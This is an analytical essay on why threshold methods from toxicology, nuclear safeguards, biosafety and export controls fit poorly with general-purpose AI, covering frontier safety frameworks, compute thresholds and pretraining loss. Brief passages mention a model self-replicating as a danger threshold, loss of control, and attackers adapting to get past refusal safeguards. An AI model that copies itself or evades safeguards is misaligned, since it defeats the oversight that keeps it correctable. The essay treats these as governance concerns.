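# Why Physical-Hazard Threshold Methods Struggle with General-Purpose AI Systems

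## How physical-hazard thresholds work and what AI took from them

In hazard regulation, a threshold is a level set in advance that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban when crossed. Food and water regulators set thresholds for poisons, nuclear inspectors for plutonium and uranium, and trade ministries for equipment that could end up in a foreign weapons programme. Laboratories that handle pathogens follow a related system of graded precautions. Since 2023, AI developers and lawmakers have adopted thresholds for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models without any single use in mind, and people use them for anything from homework to chemistry.

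The older lines depend on facts about the hazards they govern, and it takes some detail to see which facts.

### Four precedents

Toxicology has the most explicit method. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates a *reference dose* for a chemical, which is an estimate of how much people, including the more sensitive ones, can swallow every day for life without appreciable risk of harm. The method presupposes a dose-response relation, the measured link between the amount of a hazard and the harm it does. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes the procedure. Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses, compare each group with an untreated one, and identify the highest dose at which no harmful effect appears. They then divide that dose by uncertainty factors, which allow for what they don't know. They usually divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive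 than the test animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

The weedkiller glyphosate gives round numbers. In the study behind EPA's *Glyphosate (CASRN 1071-83-6)* (1987), three generations of rats ate 0, 3, 10 or 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. At 30, more of the third-generation male pups had a dilated kidney tubule. At 10, the researchers saw no effect. So:

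reference dose = 10 mg/kg/day ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg/day

For a person of 70 kg, that comes to 7 mg a day. An EPA work group verified this value in 1986, and it is used here only to illustrate the calculation. When the data are weaker, the agency applies further factors of ten, one if the study was short and another if even the lowest dose tested did harm, so greater uncertainty lowers the permitted dose. EPA still uses this approach. *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023) gives the same definition, but also allows the calculation to start from a dose estimated by a statistical model.

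The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For uranium it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more and 75 kg below that, since a state would have to enrich the weaker material further. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into bomb components, which ranges from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. It uses the quantity to decide how large a diversion inspections must detect, and the time to decide how often to inspect.

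The US Department of Energy (DOE) sets hazard thresholds for nuclear facilities by working backwards from the harm. Its standard for sorting facilities into hazard categories (DOE, 2018) starts from a radiation dose at a set distance, which is 10 rem (a unit of dose) at 30 metres for category 3 and 1 rem at just under 300 metres for the more serious category 2. DOE then calculates how many grams of each radioactive substance would produce that dose if they escaped. For cobalt-60, the thresholds are 0.256 g for category 3 and 228 g for category 2. For mixtures, the operator divides the amount of each substance by its threshold and adds up the ratios. For example, a building might hold 0.13 g of cobalt-60 and 0.12 g of strontium-90, which has a category 3 threshold of 0.194 g. Each amount is below its own threshold, but the ratios add up to about 1.13, which is above 1, so the building falls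 into category 3.

Biosafety levels superficially resemble these schemes. They run from BSL-1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for agents such as Ebola virus, and each level adds work practices, containment equipment and building features to the one below. But no measured amount of virus moves a laboratory from one level to the next. According to a guide that the trade magazine Lab Manager updated in September 2026, a level is the conclusion of a risk assessment, and the same organism can belong at different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. Among operational factors, the fifth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the standard American manual, gives the most weight to how readily a procedure throws microbes into the air. The foreword to the CDC's current sixth edition presents the manual as advice,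 not regulation. The manual's core principle is a risk assessment of each laboratory protocol, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

Export controls set thresholds on a product's technical specifications. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier states dating from 1987, applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Its founders took 500 kg to be the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead. National lists of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, set similar thresholds for the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a chip, and exporters need a licence for products that exceed them. In many cases, an exporter can tell whether a product needs a licence by comparing its specification with the list.

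### What makes such lines work

Five conditions do most of the work in these regimes, though none of the regimes meets all five perfectly.

1. *There is a quantity to measure.* Two competent inspectors who weigh the same plutonium get the same answer, whatever they think of its owner.
2. *People know how the quantity relates to harm.* EPA has the rats at 10 and at 30 mg/kg. DOE has dose coefficients and a model of how a release disperses over 30 metres.
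3. *The object stays the same after testing.* Glyphosate on sale today is the molecule that those rats ate more than forty years ago, so the old study still bears on it. Radioactive material does change, but on a schedule that physicists can calculate.
4. *A custodian answers for the limit.* A state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. At a DOE site, the contractor responsible for the facility must categorise it, and must do so by the largest inventory the building will hold.
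5. *Dangerous uses come apart from ordinary ones.* Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so a line at 20% leaves nearly all of the civil fuel trade on the less sensitive side.

Either of the first two conditions can be met without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A regulator can measure something accurately without knowing what the result implies. In other cases, everyone agrees that more of something is worse, but nobody has a unit for measuring it.

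The numbers in all of these precedents are less certain than they look. EPA concedes that the original choice of tenfold factors was "rather arbitrary", although later analysis of data gave it some support, and that the resulting dose is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. The agency warns against treating every exposure below that dose as safe and every exposure above it as unacceptable. The starting number also depends on the experiment, because a study with few animals can miss an effect that a larger one would catch, making the chemical look safer than it is. For substances that cause cancer, EPA assumes in its 1993 paper that no dose is safe, because a few molecular events in one cell might be enough to cause the disease. So even within toxicology, the method covers only harms that plausibly have a threshold.

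The nuclear figures partly reflect history and budgets. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that DOE uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because they make different assumptions about the adversary. Adopting the lower figure would require IAEA inspectors to visit about twice as often, and the agency is short of money, so any change is a political matter among member states. Moore sees an arguable gap in the system if a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying under the official quantity.

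Export thresholds have a different weakness, because manufacturers can design products that fall below them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips that combined high processing speed with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a chip with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department dropped the transfer-rate criterion and rewrote the rule around processing performance.

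Biosafety is the most difficult case for the claim that thresholds need a dose. It fails the first condition outright and rests on expert judgement, yet laboratories have organised their work around it since the 1980s. It does have a known organism, a named laboratory and a protocol that someone can read before the work begins. Graded precautions can therefore work without a number, at least where the other conditions hold reasonably well.

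### What AI developers and lawmakers borrowed

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sorted AI models into *AI Safety Levels* in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, loosely following the US biosafety levels. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the first version. Level 1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the day, which might, for example, give unreliable information about biological weapons. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or showed a low-level ability to copy and run itself. Level 4 meant considerably higher risks, with abilities beyond the best humans in some areas of concern, and Anthropic left its details for later. Each model needed the security and deployment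 safeguards for the level it had reached. During training, Anthropic was to repeat its tests each time the computation had grown fourfold.

Two things changed in the copying. A biosafety level belongs to a piece of work, and the same virus can be at level 2 in one room and level 3 in another. An AI Safety Level belongs to the model. That moves the scheme closer to the DOE categories, where a property of the object decides, but without the grams. The other change is at the top. There are four biosafety levels and no plans for a fifth, whereas Anthropic's ladder had no last rung. Kasirzadeh objects that undefined upper levels turn the standard into a moving target and suggest, perhaps falsely, that safeguards can always grow along with capabilities. The objection has force, but it is hard to see what Anthropic could have written in 2023 about models that nobody had yet built, and a made-up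 ceiling would have been worse. (The company has since revised the policy several times.)

Kasirzadeh also raises the problem that several models might each stay below a dangerous level of capability but exceed it together, when someone uses one model for the steps that another cannot manage. DOE handles the equivalent case for hazardous materials by adding up the ratios of each material's quantity to its threshold, but nobody has a comparable way to add up capabilities.

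Other developers followed with frontier safety frameworks, published policies that link thresholds to safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea in 2023. The case for setting thresholds in advance is much the same as in the older fields. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, argues that decisions about safeguards become ad hoc without thresholds, and that some precautions take so long to prepare that developers must start before the danger arrives.

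The thresholds in these frameworks and in AI law come in three main types.

A *capability threshold* names something a model can do. It is the most common type in company frameworks, and METR found it in nine of the twelve. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic training in a relevant field "meaningful" help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other means they have, in this case the tools available in 2021. Those tools serve as a baseline, somewhat as the untreated rats did in the glyphosate study. But OpenAI's threshold depends on the word "meaningful", and Anthropic's corresponding threshold depends on "significantly", so two careful evaluators could look at the same results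 and disagree about whether a model had crossed.

A *risk threshold* specifies a likelihood and a severity of harm. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, includes the standard example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might cap the yearly chance that a given model contributes to an event with more than a thousand deaths. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a severity but no probability. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Aviation regulators can specify a probability because they have decades of flights to draw on and understand how parts fail. Participants at the OECD meeting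 doubted that anyone could do so for systems that are new, keep changing and have no fixed purpose. Some objected that the nuclear industry was also young when it began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair point about timing, but reactors, unlike general-purpose models, had a single purpose.

A *compute threshold* is a number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds are the only one of the three types with a unit that an auditor could check. A Frontier Model Forum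 brief explains that they are used because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. It recommends them only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation.

Computation is easy to count but is a weak indicator of harm. Nobody can yet produce reliable risk estimates, which would address harm directly. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as the workable compromise, which is probably why most companies chose them.

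In practice the law combines the types. California uses computation and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, then requires those developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Similarly, signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. This differs from the four precedents. A DOE contractor, for example, categorises its own building but uses DOE's table of grams, whereas an AI developer also sets the thresholds it applies.

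### Five conditions and five obstacles

Each of the five conditions is hard to meet for general-purpose AI. In the table, *elicitation* means the prompting, tools, further training and computing time used to bring out what a model can do.

| Condition | Where an older regime meets it | Obstacle with general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Kilograms of plutonium | No measure of dose: computation and test scores are stand-ins |
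| A known link from quantity to harm | Kidney effects in rats at 30 mg/kg and none at 10 | Capabilities depend on elicitation, so one model can give very different results |
| An object that stays the same after testing | Glyphosate, the same molecule in every batch | Developers replace and update models within months |
| A custodian who can be held to the limit | The contractor at a DOE site | Some users actively try to defeat the limits a developer sets |
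| Dangerous uses separable from ordinary ones | The 20% line for enriched uranium | The same capabilities serve good and harmful ends across whole domains |

Some of these problems affect more than one condition. The missing dose undermines the second condition as well as the first, because a dose-response relation needs a dose. Elicitation also undermines the third, because better tools can get more out of the same weights a year later, so a result from before release may not describe what people eventually use. The custodian problem depends on whether the weights are public. While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access, which is more control than a pesticide maker has over a farmer. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and a regulator can no longer hold a single operator to the limit.

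## What comparisons between AI and other regulated fields have found

Several researchers have compared AI with older regulated industries more systematically than the table above does. They largely agree on how governments regulate those industries but disagree about whether AI differs enough to need other methods.

### Where other industries get their numbers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, looked at risk thresholds in aviation, nuclear power, space launch, shipping and the handling of hazardous materials in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (an OECD account of an expert meeting has the same title). Their review was not systematic, so it can't establish how common any practice is, but most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from another industry or country. Many accept the same risk to any one person, a one-in-a-million chance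 of death per year, possibly because of this copying. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the level is right.

Limits on accidents that kill many people vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Under British thresholds for transporting dangerous substances, one in a million is acceptable, while under Swiss thresholds for tunnels and fixed installations, one in a billion is unacceptable. An activity with a yearly chance of one in 10 million would meet the British threshold but exceed the Swiss one a hundredfold. The gap exists because officials in the two countries accept different amounts of risk. Both countries count deaths per year, so better measurement would not close it.

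Few regulators have used costs and benefits to work out an acceptable level of risk. Shipping regulators came closest, but they took their ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation, with company revenue as a proxy for benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because the value of a fundamental scientific advance may never show up in the developer's revenue.

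Each of these limits also has to specify the period or area it covers. Aviation regulators count failures per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators count them per reactor-year. The US nuclear regulator's limit for individuals applies within a mile of the plant, and its limit for the wider population applies within 50 miles. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm anywhere in the world over 12 months, but they concede that developing a biological weapon might take several years, in which case the harm would not be counted.

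The US Federal Aviation Administration used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. The regulator could add up the limits because it had a short list of the main ways a launch can hurt people. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, so a limit on the risk of biological attack leaves the model's total risk unknown.

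### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Most industries apply risk thresholds directly. A company estimates the risk of an activity and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds protections and estimates the risk again. US nuclear regulators also use their safety goals indirectly, to decide which new requirements should apply to power plants in general.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect method. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build risk models of how a capability could lead to harm, and use them to find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. For example, it might ask how good an AI model's advice on biological weapons would have to be before the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack rose too high. That level would become the capability threshold,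 and developers would test their AI models against it.

Koessler and colleagues prefer this route because, like the doubters at the OECD meeting, they consider estimates of AI risk unreliable. Estimating the risk is difficult partly because companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues judge the results of capability tests to be significantly less uncertain than risk estimates, but that is a very low standard.

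Risk estimates still matter in their scheme. A company that picks capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from chemical weapons without noticing. Measuring both in a shared unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the mismatch. Setting the limit before testing also makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever it found is acceptable. At the time of the review, companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was.

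The indirect method is weak because it relies on the same poor estimates. Nobody can say at what capability the risk becomes too high without knowing how much risk a model poses. The method does move the guesswork to an earlier stage, when there is more time to debate it, and it gives developers something they can test. Koessler and colleagues accept the limitation and want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings substantial benefits. This is reasonable given the evidence, but it also gives a lot of leeway to a company that wants to release a product.

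Critics compare general-purpose AI models to electricity, whose suppliers cannot foresee every use or be held responsible for it. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law face the same problem, since merely causing harm is not enough for liability, and that regulators must likewise specify which effects count. They suggest counting single events that cause large-scale harm for which no downstream developer could be held responsible instead. A regulator could then include an engineered outbreak and exclude job losses from automation. But this narrower scope doesn't separate the knowledge used to engineer the outbreak from the knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

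Choosing a baseline is harder for AI than for the older fields. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a threshold should cover only the increase that a model causes. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include models that competitors already sell or are about to release. If it does, each company can treat its own contribution as small, and may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Reactor operators cannot discount their own risk this way, because a second reactor nearby does not make the first one safer.

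### Who sets the line

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, focusing more on the institutions around risk thresholds than on the numbers. In all four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must demonstrate that their products are safe enough. Government inspectors and outside auditors check at the start and repeatedly afterwards. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly govern themselves under voluntary commitments, with loosely defined danger signs that may or may not lead to a loosely defined response. California and the EU have since made some duties binding.

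Their nuclear chapter shows that a mature regime does not need one agreed number. American operators must keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French limit is ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on numbers. They require the operator to argue that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and they judge each plant separately. According to Koessler and colleagues, they still treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The argument about what is practicable applies to risks between those limits. The three countries have similar technology but use thresholds quite differently, though all of them require an operator to have a licence from a regulator.

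The choice of industries limits what this comparison can establish. Behrens and Özcan picked the four because accidents in them can harm the public, in some cases across borders, and because they have well-developed systems for managing risk. They did not select for open-ended use, rapid replacement or hostile users, the features that cause problems for AI thresholds. Regulators approve a medicine, for example, for named conditions at stated doses rather than for open-ended use. Selecting industries with well-developed systems also leaves out those where thresholds failed. The comparison therefore describes successful regulation but does not show how much thresholds contributed to it.

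Behrens and Özcan also observe that many industries acquired thresholds surprisingly late, often after a disaster. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after a series of failures that included the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. This counts against treating AI as unusual, because some of the gap between AI and older industries may simply reflect AI's youth.

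*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in high-risk industries. The criteria cover how an organisation identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical risk tolerance, to name a capability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

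Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks. AI's peculiarities can't explain the gap between 35% and 52%, because at least one AI company has already committed to each of the practices involved. The reason for the remaining 48 points is unclear. A missing risk tolerance, for example, might reflect neglect or the poor estimates that made Koessler and colleagues cautious. The scores also describe written policies, and AI has no long accident record, like aviation's, that would show which of the 65 criteria prevent harm.

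### Learning from an imperfect analogy

Nuclear technology is the most popular comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on it for lessons about AI. These works cover much more than thresholds, including the early governance of new technologies, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, but Hatz argues that we can learn from the differences as well as the similarities.

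Nuclear safeguards, for example, cover plutonium, which sits in a particular place, whereas a model's weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Besides lacking a unit of measurement, safeguards for AI would therefore lack an inventory in which a theft would leave something missing.

Comparisons with other regulated fields can show that AI models change faster than pesticides and serve more purposes than reactors, but not how much each difference weakens threshold methods. People who agree on all the differences may still disagree about whether thresholds work slightly worse for AI or hardly at all. Settling that requires measurements, such as giving one model the same test with different tools and seeing how much its score changes.

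Some methods borrowed from other regulated fields can work without a measure of dose. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research, and borrows from how American agencies handle incidents in those fields. Before deployment, a developer would make a case that its system does not threaten national security. After deployment, it would promptly notify a government agency of incidents, the agency would help contain them, and developers would strengthen their defences. A scheme like this depends on people noticing trouble quickly, and it offers much less protection against a harm that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

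### Is AI really an exception?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the whole discussion is too accommodating to the AI industry. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies. They trace accepted risk thresholds back to the nuclear risk analyses of the Cold War, and argue that safety-critical and defence systems, including foundation models (large general-purpose models), must still meet them. They accuse AI developers and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that let unsafe systems through, especially into military use.

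The established approach starts with a description of what a system does and where it is used. Engineers list the ways it could fail, set a tolerable rate for each failure according to its severity, and collect evidence that the system stays within that rate. If the evidence falls short, the system stays out of service. Khlaaf and Myers West would say that a model that cannot meet this standard has failed it, while developers tend to treat this as a reason for a new standard.

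Their complaint about terminology has some independent support. Koessler and colleagues, who are much friendlier to the companies' approach, note that OpenAI's 2023 policy used the term "risk thresholds" for thresholds defined by capability, without specifying the likelihood or severity of harm. A reader who knew the term from aviation would have expected a probability.

The established approach can solve much of the problem when a general-purpose model is confined to one task. Suppose an air force uses such a model to find vehicles in surveillance images. Engineers can count misses and false alarms per thousand images and study the consequences of each kind of error. The contractor fixes the prompts and tools, which removes most of the variation caused by elicitation. The contract can also freeze the model version and require a fresh assessment before any replacement, much as British nuclear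 operators must update their safety documents when they alter a plant significantly. An enemy may disguise its vehicles or tamper with the training data, but military engineers already have to plan for enemy action. The model's knowledge of virology hardly matters if operators can only submit images.

If the same model answers questions from the public, it might correctly explain how to grow a virus to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. The model has not malfunctioned in either case, so a method that counts malfunctions would not record the attacker's use as a failure. Engineers could instead treat the safeguard as the system, define its function as refusing dangerous requests, and measure how often it fails. But the failure rate depends on how hard and how cleverly people try to get past the safeguard, and attackers change their methods once they know what it blocks.

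The dissent is stronger on the pace of releases. Developers choose how often they replace their models. An aircraft maker can't fit a new wing every few months because certification takes longer than that, and a regulator could slow AI companies in the same way. Rapid turnover is an obstacle to thresholds only if regulators accept the industry's schedule. Slowing releases would have drawbacks, including delays to safety and security improvements.

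Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore mostly right about systems with a defined use, and they deserve more attention from people who treat all AI as a special case. For a model that can be asked anything, their principle would mean withholding the model until someone worked out what would count as evidence of safety. That policy is coherent, but it provides neither the evidence nor a threshold for regulators to use.

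### A proposed hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is the most direct attempt to copy the older regimes. Its sponsor, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled it on November 17, 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Kelly objects that a handful of AI developers write their own rules, while nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with matching safeguards.

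Under the plan, federal agencies would set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. These agencies would include the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. Developers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face separate requirements for risk assessment and independent testing. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

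Kelly's two precedents work in different ways, and Kelly does not choose between them in the plan. The Energy Department's scale works by arithmetic, so a similar scale for AI would need a quantity, and computation is the only obvious candidate. A scale like the biosafety levels would need experts to judge particular uses, but Kelly, like Anthropic in 2023, would assign the level to the model.

The plan does more to address the other obstacles. Companies would no longer set the thresholds they have to observe, which is the difference between AI and other regulated fields that Behrens and Özcan found most consistently. If the government could hire enough examiners to be present while companies built their models, the examiners could repeat tests as tools improved and check each new version before release. The military requirements should be the easiest to carry out, because the examiners would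 know what each system was for.

Six months is a short time to develop the scale itself. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised an earlier proposal for a federal framework because its evaluations of severe risks, its audits and its comparable company reports all relied on methods that did not yet exist. The institute expected it to take years to build those methods and a body of certified assessors. The criticism applies at least as well to a scale meant to cover loss of control, for which the institute found no metrics. The agencies could still meet Kelly's deadline by publishing provisional levels and revising them later. They should choose those levels carefully, since inspectors still use the IAEA's provisional figures from 1977.

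## Measurements of compute, loss and benchmark scores as substitutes for dose

A hazard scale like Senator Kelly's needs a quantity to measure. For AI, the four serious candidates are the computation used in training, the model's error in predicting text, its combined score on many tests, and the length of the tasks it can finish.

A good substitute for dose would meet four conditions. It would be comparable across developers, so that a reading meant the same thing at OpenAI as at Anthropic. It would rise with danger. It would be hard to manipulate, so that a developer could not get a lower reading without making the model less dangerous. It would also cover every route to the harm, because a model with a low reading could otherwise cause the harm by a route that was not measured. The mass of plutonium does well on all four. Inspectors can weigh plutonium anywhere, more of it makes more bombs,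 and a state that wants a lower reading has to give some up or hide it. The IAEA also counts uranium, which the state could use instead.

### Training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, it comes to about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore takes:

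6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

That amount of compute is just over the EU's threshold. Compute is the only candidate measure that lets auditors compare the figure with the number of chips the developer ran and how long they ran, and lets regulators know which models to examine before anyone has built them.

The thresholds date from 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold covered the strongest model of the day and few others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which was above any model then known, and required developers to report to the government on models that crossed it. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept 10^26 for its own law. EPA worked from studies of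 harm in rats, but these thresholds were guesses about which models would be worth watching.

By late 2026, the American threshold of 10^26 training operations was missing many of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces the attempts that score well.

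A commenter there, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models exceeding the line. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and were trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The formula then gives roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, well over the European line and under the American one. These are an outsider's guesses, but they fit what Kaplan disclosed.

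Anthropic presumably remains subject to California's law because of its largest models. A company whose best models all stayed below the threshold would be exempt from the law's duties, even if those models were as capable as Anthropic's.

Better algorithms cause this erosion. Vladimir_Nesov estimated that methods from 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation as earlier ones. If so, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 10^26, and any further improvement would take it below the threshold without reducing its capabilities. A legislature could lower the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so, and each reduction would cover more models that nobody is worried about. backslashN saw a larger problem for international agreements in which inspectors would watch the biggest computing clusters, because inspectors would have to find more clusters as dangerous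 models came to need less computation.

Compute is fairly comparable between developers, though less so than it appears. Chips can do the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers or faster 8-bit ones, and a plain count of operations doesn't distinguish between them. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the total then depends on whether the rule counts the large model's operations. A huge training run is hard to hide, but a developer can easily stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping at 9 × 10^25. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, and increasing that has been one of the main ways developers have improved their models since 2024.

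### Pretraining loss

Better algorithms let developers reach a lower loss with the same computation, so a threshold on pretraining loss doesn't become outdated the way a compute threshold does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Tenobrus, of METR, gives this reason for preferring loss.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it does this on text that the developer held back. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

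loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three correct tokens, the negative natural logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, about 1.03. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, and raising *e* to its power gives the perplexity.

OpenAI published its own figures on November 22, 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training a model as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for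 GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric averages) of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. This is the reason for the proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

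The limit might start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

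Some caution about that bend is reasonable, because Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is a measurement artifact and that OpenAI concedes its sample of held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it is an artifact, and so large a change would be surprising if it were accidental. But "seven times faster" describes only the loss, and nobody knows whether danger also rose seven times faster or by a much smaller or larger factor.

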